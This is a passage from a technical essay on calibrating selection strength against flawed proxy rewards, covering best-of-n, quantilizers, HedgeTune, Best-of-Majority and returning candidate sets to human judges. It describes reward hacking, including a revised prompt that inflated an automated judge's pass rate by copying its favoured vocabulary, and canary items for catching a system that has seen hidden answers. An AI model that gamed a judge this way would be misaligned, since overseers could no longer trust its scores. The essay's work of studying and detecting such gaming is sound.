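| Percentile band | Average true reward | Base distribution | Best-of-6 | Best-of-100 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 50th | 0.25 | 50% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 50th to 80th | 0.65 | 30% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
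| 80th to 90th | 0.85 | 10% | 27% | 0% | 50% |
| 90th to 95th | 0.925 | 5% | 20% | 1% | 25% |
| 95th to 99th | 0.97 | 4% | 21% | 36% | 20% |
| top 1% | −1 | 1% | 6% | 63% | 5% |
| **Estimated true reward** | | 0.48 | 0.72 | −0.28 | 0.80 |

The estimate for best-of-6 is slightly below the exact value of 0.74, because best-of-n picks more often from the upper end of each band. Narrower bands reduce this error.

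The peak is fairly flat here, with every *n* from 4 to 10 within about 0.02 of the best. If the judgements show no clear difference between two strengths, the weaker one is better, since it needs fewer draws and keeps the largest probability ratio lower.

The winner's curse also applies to settings. A designer who compares twenty strengths and keeps the one with the highest estimate will tend to keep one whose estimate is too high by chance, so the last step uses new prompts. Judges can compare the chosen rule's outputs with base outputs without knowing which is which. With 100 comparisons, the win rate is accurate to about 10 percentage points either way, and with 400, to about 5. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that developers who keep adjusting the setting after looking at the results will also need a final set of prompts that they haven't used.

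Testing on new inputs doesn't make up for a flawed judge. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised an automated judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt contained vocabulary copied from what the judge favored, and the system's precision at identifying defects hadn't changed. Testing on new inputs with the same judge could easily have failed to reveal this. The judgements in step 5 should therefore come from people, from tests of correctness, or at least from a model that is unlikely to make the same errors as the proxy.

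The procedure finds one selection strength for all prompts. If the true reward peaks at *n* = 3 for some kinds of prompt and at *n* = 300 for others, the average curve may peak at a value that suits neither. If the system can distinguish these kinds of prompt, the strength is worth calibrating separately for each.

### Where the judgements have to lie

A random sample of 200 outputs will include only about two from the top 1% by score, and there is a 13% chance that it will include none. Since 63% of best-of-100's choices come from the top 1%, most of its estimate would depend on those two judgements. If judgements in the top 1% have a standard deviation of 1, the average of two has a standard error of 0.71, which contributes an error of about 0.45 to the estimate. With 50 judgements in the top 1%, that error falls to 0.09.

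Getting those 50 judgements requires drawing more outputs, but not judging more of them. A designer can draw 10,000 outputs, rank them with the proxy, judge 50 of the top 100, and use the other 150 judgements on the lower bands.

If fifty outputs from that band are judged and none is flawed, the band's flaw rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. Best-of-100 could then return a flawed output nearly 4% of the time. That may be acceptable if the flaw is a clumsy answer. But if one flawed output does as much harm as 100 good ones do good, the system would do more harm than good at that rate.

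The top band also has to get narrower as *n* grows. When *n* is large, about 63% of best-of-n's choices come from the top 1/*n* of the ranking, and about 10% come from the top 1/(10*n*). Best-of-1,000 therefore depends mainly on the top 0.1%. If 50 judgements were spread evenly over the top 1%, only about five would fall in that range. I would treat any estimate as a guess if the top 1/*n* contains fewer than a few dozen judgements.

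Quantilizers are easier to calibrate. With *q* = 0.1, a quantilizer chooses evenly from the top tenth, so judgements spread evenly over that tenth have the same distribution as its choices.

### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, automate the search for the peak. They call the selection strength at the peak the *hacking threshold*.

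Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes pairs of proxy and true rewards and converts the proxy rewards to percentiles. It then finds the strength at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero. If *t*(*u*) is the true reward at percentile *u*, the condition for best-of-n is

$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor 1 + *n* log *u* is positive when the percentile *u* is above e<sup>−1/*n*</sup>, which is 0.905 when *n* = 10. Raising *n* slightly makes outputs above that percentile more common and outputs below it less common. At the *n* where the true reward peaks, the effects of these two changes on it cancel.

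In their toy example, the true reward is proportional to *u*<sup>12</sup>(1 − *u*), which rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. With the highest true reward scaled to 1, best-of-n gets 0.19 at *n* = 1, peaks at 0.68 at *n* = 12 or 13, and falls to 0.32 at *n* = 80. HedgeTune correctly finds this peak.

HedgeTune needs only the scored pairs, not access to the language model. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting the true rewards from a language model acting as judge, or from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every output. A developer who changes the model, the proxy or the mix of prompts should expect to repeat this calibration, though they describe it as one-time.

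The same paper introduces *Best-of-Poisson*, which returns the highest-scoring of a random number of outputs. That number is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, so it averages μ + 1. The probability ratio at percentile *u* is

$$(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)},$$

which reaches its maximum of μ + 1 at the top. Since μ can be any positive number, a designer can choose strengths in between best-of-1 and best-of-2, for example.

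Best-of-Poisson also comes very close to exponential weighting. For the same average percentile, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher, and it has only one setting to tune, whereas soft best-of-n has two. But best-of-9 was already within about 0.01 of exponential weighting in the earlier comparison, so the finer control matters mostly when selection is weak.

### What the HedgeTune experiments found

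The first experiment used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, all written by Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. A reward model's scores served as the true reward. To make the proxy, Khalaf and colleagues copied those scores and reversed the order of the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, so that among these, better summaries got lower proxy scores. They then measured how often the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10%.

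Best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson both improved, then got worse. Even with only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its best temperature beat best-of-n by about 10% once *n* reached roughly 50. This confirms that the arithmetic works when the flaw is at the top and the true reward of every output is known. It doesn't test how well a designer could find the same setting from a few hundred judgements.

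The second experiment is more realistic. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward. The researchers trained much smaller proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 of its comparisons, with either correct labels or 25% noisy labels. They repeated each training run with four random seeds. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

Over-optimisation was worse with noisy labels and with less training data. Some proxies were so poor that the true reward fell from the start, so *n* = 1 was the best setting. Where the true reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed almost level as *n* increased. The paper's June 2025 version presents these results as curves and doesn't describe checking the chosen settings on separate prompts, so the results probably make the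 method look slightly better than it is.

In their NeurIPS slides, Khalaf and colleagues add tests on MMLU Pro and GPQA, two sets of hard exam-style questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters. The questions have known answers, so the true reward is easy to measure. They report that calibration again reduced over-optimisation.

Calibration can also set how much to trust each of several scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines language models and reward models, tuning the weight of each on a small set of trusted samples. The poster reports that the calibrated combination kept improving with more draws and outperformed best-of-n with various reward models.

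### The curve can turn more than once

HedgeTune searches for a single selection strength at which the slope of the expected true reward is zero. Khalaf and colleagues justify this with a theorem that the expected true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Its curve can therefore have only four shapes, which they tell apart by the slope of the true reward at the two ends of the proxy's ranking.

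| Shape of the curve | Slope at the bottom of the ranking | Slope at the top |
|---|---|---|
| keeps improving | not negative | not negative |
| improves, then declines ("reward hacking") | positive | negative |
| declines, then improves ("reward grokking") | negative | positive |
| declines from the start | not positive | not positive |

The slope at the top determines what happens at very large *n*. The slope at the bottom is much less useful, because it describes the formula as *n* approaches zero, where the formula would favour the worst-scoring outputs, and real selection starts at *n* = 1. If the true reward rises over the bottom 1% of the ranking and falls over the rest, the table predicts an improvement followed by a decline, but best-of-2 is already worse than the base distribution. The correlation between true reward and proxy percentile is a better test, because best-of-2 beats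 the base distribution exactly when that correlation is positive.

The theorem itself is too strong. As printed, it covers best-of-n with any true reward that is bounded and never negative. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 60th and 80th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. The expected true reward of best-of-n is then

$$0.8^{\,n}-0.6^{\,n}+1-0.999^{\,n}.$$

| *n* | 1 | 3 | 20 | 5,000 |
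|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.99 |

This curve has two turning points. As selection gets stronger, choices move first into the good band between the 60th and 80th percentiles, then into the worthless region above it, and finally into the top 0.1%, where every output is good.

I found no extra condition that would exclude this example. According to the paper's appendix, the only assumption about the true reward is that it is bounded, and the slides by Khalaf and colleagues repeat the claim without adding a condition.

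The gap seems to be in the last step of the proof, which uses a theorem by Samuel Karlin. Roughly, the theorem is that if a fixed function changes sign once, its average under a family of distributions like these changes sign at most once as the strength varies. But the function in the proof includes the factor 1/*n* + log *u*, so it changes with *n*.

A weaker result does hold. For a smooth *t*(*u*), integrating by parts gives the slope of the expected true reward *f*(*n*) as

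$$f'(n)=\int_0^1 t'(u)\,u^n\log\frac{1}{u}\,du.$$

Here the function being averaged, *t*′(*u*) log(1/*u*), doesn't depend on *n*. By Karlin's theorem, the expected true reward therefore changes direction as *n* grows at most as many times as the true reward does along the proxy's ranking. If outputs get better up to some percentile and then get worse, the expected true reward has at most one peak and HedgeTune's search is sound. Both the one-per-cent example and the toy example fit this pattern.

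If the curve is less regular, a designer should compute all of it, from *n* = 1 to the largest feasible *n*, instead of solving for a zero slope. In the two-turn example, a search for a zero slope could stop at the small peak at *n* = 3, or even at the low point near *n* = 24. Computing the whole curve needs no extra judgements. Late improvements also occurred in some of the second experiment's runs, where the true reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium *n* and then rose suddenly at large *n*.

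A late rise is only as credible as the judgements supporting it, which here would have to come from the top 0.1%. The percentile curve may also suggest a better rule. In this example, sampling evenly between the 60th and 80th percentiles would give a true reward of 1, and no output would become more than five times as likely as before.

### Mild selection and common errors

In most of the examples so far, the proxy's worst errors are on rare outputs, which weak selection seldom reaches. Wahi gives an example in which the error is already common. It has five possible outputs and two proxies, and the numbers come from exact calculation, without a language model.

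| Output | Base probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, *d* and *e*. Proxy B is almost perfect, except that it gives its highest score to *a*, a worthless output that makes up half of the base distribution. Without selection, the expected true reward is 0.31.

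Under proxy A, best-of-n peaks at 0.68 when *n* = 8, then falls towards 0.10 as it selects *e* more often. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.2 does better, at 0.79, because the top fifth is mostly *c*.

Under proxy B, even light selection lowers the true reward, to 0.18 with best-of-2 and 0.05 with best-of-4. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 always returns *a* and gets 0. Limiting distance from the base distribution may not prevent this, because best-of-2 makes no output more than 1.5 times as likely as before and has a KL divergence of only 0.17.

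Taylor's guarantee still holds, since the quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 only doubles the average hidden cost. But that cost was already 0.45 before selection, and doubling it to 0.9 cancels out the whole proxy reward.

Wahi also compares exponential weighting with a restricted family of distributions that stands in for changes to a prompt. Under proxy A, the true reward from exponential weighting peaks at 0.67 and drops to 0.40 at the strongest setting tested. The restricted family ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate entirely on *e*. Under proxy B, the restriction doesn't help, and the true reward falls to 0.04.

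Common errors like this one take few judgements to detect. About half of a random sample of judged outputs would be *a*, so even 20 random judgements would almost certainly show that the top half of proxy B's ranking is worthless. A calibration set therefore needs some judgements spread over the whole ranking to catch common errors, as well as the judgements concentrated at the top to catch rare ones.

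### When no independent judgement is available

A designer can choose how hard to select even when people can only say which of two outputs is better, without scoring either one. The designer can run best-of-n at *n* = 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, have people compare the results with base outputs, and keep the *n* with the highest win rate. Khalaf and colleagues also recommend an ordinary search over settings when only preference data is available.

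Without any judgements, no method can find the peak. Watching for the proxy reward to level off doesn't work, because the true reward may have started falling long before. The designer therefore has to set a cautious limit, and the first few draws raise the proxy score the most. Best-of-4 has an average proxy percentile of 0.80 and makes no output more than four times as likely as before. Best-of-100 raises the average to 0.99 but can make an output up to 100 times as likely. Proxy B shows that even light selection can do harm, so where mistakes would be serious and nobody can check the proxy, it is safer not to select on it.

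A second proxy that the system doesn't use for selection can provide some warning. The designer raises the strength of selection step by step and tracks the second proxy's score. If that score starts to fall, selection has probably gone too far, but it may also keep rising because the two proxies share the same errors. Shared errors also limit panels of automated judges. Wahi notes that a selector can prefer outputs that every judge rates well over those that one judge rates very highly, but the judges on a varied panel can still all overrate long answers or familiar phrases.

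*Canaries* are test items built to expose one particular kind of cheating. In Wahi's version, the answer marked as correct is deliberately inappropriate, so a system that does the task honestly shouldn't produce it. A system that gives it anyway may have gained access to the hidden answers, but the match could also be a coincidence or a scoring bug, so someone should investigate. A clean result is little evidence about other exploits, such as padding an answer to raise its proxy score.

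Independent judgement is often missing because of a limited budget, but even a very small check helps. Someone who reads 20 outputs from the region where the rule makes most of its choices and finds nothing wrong can rule out a flaw rate above about 14% there, at 95% confidence. This check is too weak to rule out rare disasters, but in the one-per-cent example the first output would have revealed the flaw.

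## Returning several candidates for someone else to judge

If someone whose judgement is more reliable than the proxy will review the results anyway, the system can return several outputs and let that person choose. Only one output then needs to be good, as long as the judge can tell which one it is.

### Optimisation methods that return sets

Bayesian optimisation searches for good designs when each test is expensive. It fits a statistical model to past tests, uses the model to choose the next one, and normally returns the single best design. Maus, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Discovering Many Diverse Solutions with Bayesian Optimization* that returning only one design is risky. A molecule with strong antibiotic activity in the laboratory may later prove unsafe or ineffective in people, and nobody can test for that during the search.

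Their method, ROBOT, looks for a ranked list of designs instead. Let *f* be the objective, δ a measure of difference that the user supplies, and τ the smallest difference allowed. The list is

$$x_1=\arg\max_x f(x),\qquad x_i=\arg\max_x f(x)\ \text{ subject to }\ \delta(x,x_j)\ge\tau\ \text{ for all } j<i.$$

ROBOT's first design is the ordinary optimum, and each later one is the best design that differs enough from all the earlier ones. ROBOT doesn't try to maximise the difference beyond that. Maus and colleagues reason that once two molecules differ enough to have largely unrelated chemical properties, making them differ more has little value.

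Integer programming finds the cheapest plan when some decisions are whole numbers, such as how many warehouses to open. These problems often have a huge number of nearly equal answers. Ahanor, Medal and Trapp (2022), in *Diversitree*, cite a routing problem and a facility-location problem that each have more than 10,000 solutions within 1% of the optimum. If *X* is the set of feasible plans and *z*\* is the lowest cost, the near-optimal set for a tolerance η is

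$$S_\eta=\{x\in X:\ \text{cost}(x)\le(1+\eta)\,z^*\}.$$

The planner receives a small subset of *S*<sub>η</sub>, chosen to be as diverse as possible. One reason for offering several plans is that planners often notice that a proposed plan breaks a constraint missing from the model. A varied set may already include a plan that satisfies the constraint, which would save them from adding it and solving the problem again. A set also lets them weigh considerations that are hard to express as a formula.

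The usual procedure collects near-optimal plans and then picks a varied subset. On large problems the collection has to stop early, perhaps after 10,000 plans, and those may all be similar. Ahanor and colleagues therefore make the search itself favour variety. On 36 test problems, their plans were up to 190% more diverse than those from a leading method. They did not measure whether planners made better decisions as a result.

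Both methods still use the proxy to judge quality. ROBOT's first design is always the one with the highest proxy reward, so if it is flawed, only the other designs on the list can offer any protection.

### What a judge adds in the one-per-cent example

In the one-per-cent example, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs is flawed 63% of the time. The top three are all flawed only when at least three of the 100 draws land in the top 1%, which happens 7.9% of the time. Three independent draws from the top 20% are each flawed 5% of the time, so all three are flawed with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

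The table shows the value of such sets to a judge who always picks the output with the highest true reward and to one who ranks outputs by the same proxy as the system.

| Outputs returned | Chance that all are flawed | True reward, perfect judge | True reward, judge who uses the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 1 of 100 | 63% | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| top 3 of 100 | 7.9% | 0.82 | −0.28 |
| top 5 of 100 | 0.3% | 0.97 | −0.28 |
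| one draw from the top 20% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| three draws from the top 20% | 0.01% | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| three draws from the top 60% | 0.0005% | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Most of the perfect judge's gain comes from rejecting flawed outputs. Given three draws from the top 20%, someone who rejects the flawed ones and picks at random among the rest still gets 0.89.

The judge who uses the proxy does worse with three draws than with one. All the flawed outputs are at the top of the ranking, so this judge picks a flawed one whenever the set contains one. That happens 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³), compared with 5% for a single draw. The second round of selection undoes part of the protection of random sampling.

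A quantilizer's guarantee weakens in the same way. If each of *k* draws produces an output with at most 1/*q* times its base probability, the chance that the set contains that output is at most *k*/*q* times its base probability. A judge who always picked the most harmful member could therefore raise the hidden harm to as much as *k*/*q* times the base level. With three draws from the top 20%, the limit rises from 5 to 15 times the base level. In the example, judging by the proxy raises the flaw rate from 1% to 14%, close to the guarantee's limit of 15%.

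Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a judge catches some of the flawed outputs, never rejects a good one, and picks the highest proxy reward among the rest. With three draws from the top 20%, this judge must catch about two thirds of the flaws to end up with fewer flawed choices than a single draw would give. With ten draws, the figure is about 90%, because one missed flaw is enough to win. (Matching the single draw's average true reward is easier. With three draws, it takes a judge who catches about half the flaws, since the unflawed choices are better.)

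With a very good judge, the top five of 100 outputs beat three random draws, because the best outputs in this example score just below the flawed ones on the proxy. A judge who trusts the proxy would choose very badly from the same five, because the flawed outputs score highest.

### Best-of-Majority

In *Best-of-Majority*, Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) study how to choose which candidates to return. A system draws *N* answers to a question and submits *k* of them, and only the best submitted answer counts, which amounts to assuming a perfect judge. They measure a selection rule by its *regret*, the average gap between the best submitted answer and the best possible answer, and show that two common rules can get worse as *N* grows.

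*Majority voting* submits the most common answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. The most common answer among 1,000 draws is then almost always wrong, while a single draw is right 30% of the time. If the system can submit *k* answers, it misses the right one only when at least *k* wrong answers are each more common. Weighting the votes by reward doesn't always help, even when the rewards are exact. If each vote counts in proportion to its reward, a half-right answer still beats the fully right one when it is three times as common.

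Best-of-n submits the *k* answers with the highest proxy rewards among the *n* it draws. It fails when the proxy overrates rare answers. Suppose the right answer has a base probability of 10%, and the proxy scores three wrong answers higher, each with a base probability of 1 in 1,000. With *k* = 3 and 50 draws, the submitted set includes the right answer 99% of the time. With 5,000 draws, it does so only 2% of the time, because all three overrated answers are usually drawn and fill the three places.

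Best-of-Majority combines the two rules:

1. Draw *N* answers and count how often each one appears.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the draws is below a threshold α.
3. Submit the *k* remaining answers with the highest proxy rewards.

In the last example, a threshold of 7.5% removes the overrated answers, which each appear only about five times in 5,000 draws, and keeps the right answer, which appears about 500 times. With only 50 draws, however, the filter also removes the right answer a quarter of the time.

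The filter also limits the probability ratio. An answer with a base probability of at least α can't become more than 1/α times as likely, even if the system returns it every time. This limit is approximate because observed frequencies only approximate base probabilities, but it has the same purpose as a quantilizer's limit of 1/*q*.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose the system submits *k* answers that each have a base probability of at least α, and the proxy is wrong by at least Δ on all of them. These answers alone add *k*αΔ² to the proxy's average squared error on base outputs. If that average is at most ε², then

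$$\Delta\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k\,\alpha}}.$$

At least one submitted answer must therefore have an error this small. Di and colleagues set α to three quarters of the right answer's base probability. If *C* is the reciprocal of that probability, then with enough draws the regret is at most about √(*C*ε²/*k*), ignoring constants and logarithms, plus the proxy's error on the right answer. They prove that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor when *C* is at least 2*k*. Submitting four answers instead of one halves the square-root term but doesn't change the term for the proxy's error on the right answer.

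The improvement is much slower than in the one-per-cent example, where taking three draws instead of one made total failure 400 times less likely. The guarantee allows for the worst case, in which the proxy's errors on a question all fall on the answers the system submits.

A designer can't set α this way in practice, because the right value depends on how often the model finds the right answer. If the right answer is rarer than α, the filter will nearly always discard it once *N* is large. Best-of-Majority therefore suits questions that the model answers correctly fairly often. The theory also assumes exactly one best answer, which is reasonable for an arithmetic problem but not for an essay.

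Di and colleagues tested the rule on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated the answers, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored them. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one submitted answer was right.

| Rule | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Majority voting | 86.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
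| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.005 | 86.8 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.015 | 87.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

With one answer allowed, the filter adds 3 to 4 percentage points over best-of-n but at most 1 point over majority voting. With ten answers allowed, the rules differ by at most two problems solved, because nearly all the selection then comes from checking the answers against the key. On a set of competition problems, best-of-n's results tended to fall as *N* rose from 100 to 2,000, while Best-of-Majority's stayed fairly steady, as the theory predicts.

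Voting had already proved useful after ranking. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) ranked solutions with a proxy, a verifier trained to predict whether a solution is correct, and then took a vote among the top few. Choosing only the top-ranked solution worked better as the number of solutions rose to 400, and worse beyond that. They attributed the decline to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

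Voting among the verifier's top-ranked solutions gave better results than taking the top one. With 100 solutions, voting among the top 3 to 5 worked best, and with 3,200, voting among about the top 30 did. The models tested were from the GPT-3 generation, so the numbers are dated. The method works when overrated solutions reach different wrong answers while the correct ones agree.

### When no two answers are the same

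Counting identical answers works for short ones such as "42", but a model will almost never write the same page of text twice. In 1,000 long answers, each one usually appears once, so a frequency threshold either keeps them all or discards them all.

One remedy is to count groups of equivalent answers. Di and colleagues did this for mathematics by extracting the final answer from each solution, grouping answers that were mathematically equivalent, and giving each group the average proxy reward of its solutions. A developer could group programs that produce the same outputs on the same inputs, and a model could group replies to a request for advice by what they recommend.

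The grouping determines which errors the filter can catch. If 100 medical replies are grouped by drug, and one of the 40 that recommend the same drug gives ten times the right dose, the whole group passes the filter, including the dangerous reply. Grouping by drug and dose would separate that reply from the others. But if the groups are too fine, every reply ends up in its own group. The distance penalty in regularised best-of-n doesn't need fixed groups, though it also depends on how the designer measures distance.

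Another option is to give all the candidates to a language model and ask it to write one final answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) reports that this beat single answers and majority voting on four mathematics competitions, with three open models. The paper also tests different levels of randomness in the first attempts, averaging results over three of the competitions.

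| Sampling temperature | One attempt correct | At least one attempt correct | Combined answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65.8% | 81.0% | 74.1% |
| 0.8 | 65.8% | 81.3% | 74.9% |
| 1.0 | 65.7% | 81.7% | 75.2% |

The single attempts were equally good at every temperature, but the more varied sets led to slightly better final answers. In other tests on two of these models, accuracy after repeated rounds of combining never exceeded the chance that at least one of four first attempts was correct. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the models can't build a correct solution out of incorrect ones.

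That conclusion is probably too strong. In one of their own training experiments, a model averaged 31.5% accuracy after three rounds of combining attempts, although a set of four first attempts included a correct one only 27.4% of the time. Repeated rounds can draw on more than four first attempts, and a model may also solve a problem from scratch while reading other attempts.

Combining answers can also lower the score when the model is a poor judge. A 4-billion-parameter model without further training scored 15.5% on its first attempts and 11.5% after three rounds of combining its own answers.

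### Training a model to give varied answers

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model's candidates more alike, which makes a set of them less useful. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to pass as many tests as possible. On one set of programming problems, its single-attempt success rate rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but its chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6% because training had made some rare correct programs even rarer.

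One proposal, called max@*k*, trains the model to maximize the expected highest reward among *k* answers. This rewards a model for occasionally finding an excellent answer even if its average answer is no better.

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, reward variety more directly. Many rewards are combinations of several scores, such as one for each test that a program has to pass. Their method keeps the scores separate. The model writes several answers in a row, three in the experiments, and can see the earlier ones as it writes the next. Training then draws random weightings of the scores, finds the best answer under each weighting, and rewards the whole set with the average:

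$$R(S)=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{y\in S}\ w\cdot r(y)\Big].$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the list of scores for answer *y*, and *w* is a random set of weights that add up to 1. With two scores, a pair of identical answers that get 0.6 on both has a set reward of 0.6. A pair of specialists, one scoring 1 and 0 and the other 0 and 1, has a set reward of 0.75, because one of them always does well under the current weights. Adding one of the 0.6 answers to the two specialists raises the reward only to 0.76.

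The table shows the average reward of the best of 3 or 30 answers on two tasks. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The maze in the other task contains treasure and hazards, and no single route can handle them all perfectly.

| Training | MuSiQue, best of 3 | MuSiQue, best of 30 | Maze, best of 3 | Maze, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
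| ordinary, on one combined score | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| max@*k* | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Vector Policy Optimization | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

After ordinary training, the model gains almost nothing from giving 30 answers instead of three. Vector Policy Optimization gains more from large sets than max@*k* does, though max@*k* is slightly ahead with three answers. In the maze, however, the untrained model beats every trained model at 30 answers, so training made the results worse for someone who can check 30 routes.

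Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also found that ordinary training did better on a programming benchmark when the model had only one attempt. The method needs separate scores that disagree. When they tried five scores for general helpfulness that nearly always agreed, it did no better than training on one combined score.

The experiments do not show whether returning several answers helps when the score is imperfect. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues chose the best answer using the same combined score that ordinary training optimises, so the proxy reward and the true reward were identical. The set reward encourages answers that differ in their measured scores, but if every score overrates confident prose, all three answers can differ in style and still be confidently wrong.

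### Shared flaws and limited attention

The figure of once in 8,000 depends on the three draws being flawed independently. If the second and third answers are rewordings of the first in a fifth of all sets, all three are flawed about 1% of the time, or about 80 times as often.

Answers that are worded differently can still contain the same mistake. In one problem from Cobbe and colleagues' paper, Bob spends $27,000 on books for three schools at $500 per hundred books, and the task is to find how many books each school gets. The answer is 1,800. A fine-tuned model answered 18 because it divided by $500 and treated the resulting 54 lots of a hundred as 54 books. A verifier of the same size chose a solution with the same mistake. If most of a model's solutions go wrong in this way, voting will select the wrong answer, and returning a varied set of explanations will only make the mistake harder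 to notice.

The judge's time also limits the size of the set. In the one-per-cent example, a perfect judge choosing among independent draws from the top 20% gets the following results.

| Outputs to read | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true reward | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The second output adds 0.12, the third 0.02 and the fourth 0.01. If reading another output takes effort equivalent to 0.015, it is best to return three. A longer list may also make the judge read each output less carefully. If the judge catches 90% of flaws among three outputs but only 70% among ten, and otherwise follows the proxy, the chance of choosing a flawed output rises from about 1.5% to 14%.

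Judges may also share the proxy's errors, since a reward model trained on human preferences may have learned to overrate length or confidence from people with the same bias as the judges. A judge is most likely to correct the proxy's errors when they can do something the proxy can't, such as run a program, look up a reference or measure a molecule.

### Choosing the number of candidates and the spread

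The best way to choose *k* is to measure how often flaws occur together. A designer can take several outputs per prompt from the part of the ranking that the system will use, and have trusted judges mark the flawed ones. If *c* of the *n* outputs judged for a prompt are flawed, the share of possible sets of *k* in which every member is flawed is

$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Averaging this over the prompts estimates how often a returned set would contain nothing good. Suppose the judges mark ten outputs for each of 100 prompts, and find all ten flawed on four prompts and one flawed on ten others. The overall flaw rate is 5%, as in the one-per-cent example, but a set of three would contain only flawed outputs 4% of the time, instead of the 0.01% expected if flaws were independent. Sets of two already do as well as sets of three, so more candidates from the same source would only waste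 the judge's time. The designer would do better to find out what went wrong on those four prompts.

The designer can then test the judge by mixing known flawed outputs into some sets and counting how many the judge picks. If the judge reliably avoids them, the designer can keep the value of *q* that suits a single output and add candidates until the gain no longer justifies the reading time. If the judge often picks them, the designer can multiply *q* by *k*, which keeps the limit on hidden harm where it was. With three draws, this means sampling from the top 60% instead of the top 20%. In the one-per-cent example, this change lowers true reward by 0.10 if the judge is perfect, but raises it by 0.09 if the judge follows the proxy. If the judge has no information beyond the proxy, one random draw is better than asking the judge to choose among several at either value of *q*.

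The measure of difference used to spread out the candidates should reflect how outputs fail. Two wordings of one proof are more likely to share a flaw than two proofs that use different methods. To test a measure, the designer can take pairs of judged outputs for the same prompt in which one is flawed, and check whether the other is flawed less often as the distance between them grows. The minimum distance between candidates can be set at the point where this rate stops falling. If the rate never falls, the measure is tracking something irrelevant, such as vocabulary.

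Choosing the most varied set possible is riskier than requiring a minimum distance between outputs, because the strangest output is usually the furthest from the rest. Suppose a system draws 100 outputs, keeps the top 20, and returns three. If it picks the three at random, an output's chance of being returned is at most 15 times its base probability. If it picks the three that differ most, it may return a rare and bizarre output every time that output reaches the top 20, which raises the limit to 100 times.

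## Whether results from small problems hold for text

Taylor's limit on hidden costs holds equally well for small problems and for text. Its proof compares probabilities one output at a time, so the limit doesn't depend on how many outputs there are or in how many ways they differ. It applies to a trading system with five possible actions, which is small enough to analyse by hand, and to a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which can write about 10<sup>940</sup> different texts of 200 tokens.

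Results that depend only on the proxy's ranking carry over too. Best-of-100 has an average proxy percentile of 0.99 whether it chooses among numbers or essays. The one-per-cent example also gives the same true rewards for both, as long as the top 1% of essays are worth −1. That condition may fail, because how quality changes along the ranking depends on the task, and often on its *dimension*, the number of independent ways in which outputs can differ.

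### Good outputs become rare as dimension grows

Suppose an output is a point in a *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1, and its reward is 1 minus the square of its distance from the centre. Outputs within 0.1 of the centre have rewards within 0.01 of the maximum. A ball's volume is proportional to its radius to the power *d*, so these near-optimal outputs fill a fraction 0.1<sup>*d*</sup> of the ball. The table assumes that the base distribution is uniform over the ball.

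| Dimensions | Share within 0.01 of the maximum | Average reward, base distribution | Average reward, quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 10<sup>−20</sup> | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 10<sup>−100</sup> | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The quantilizer has an average proxy percentile of 0.95 and the same limit on hidden harm in every row. But an output at that percentile is excellent in 2 dimensions and poor in 100.

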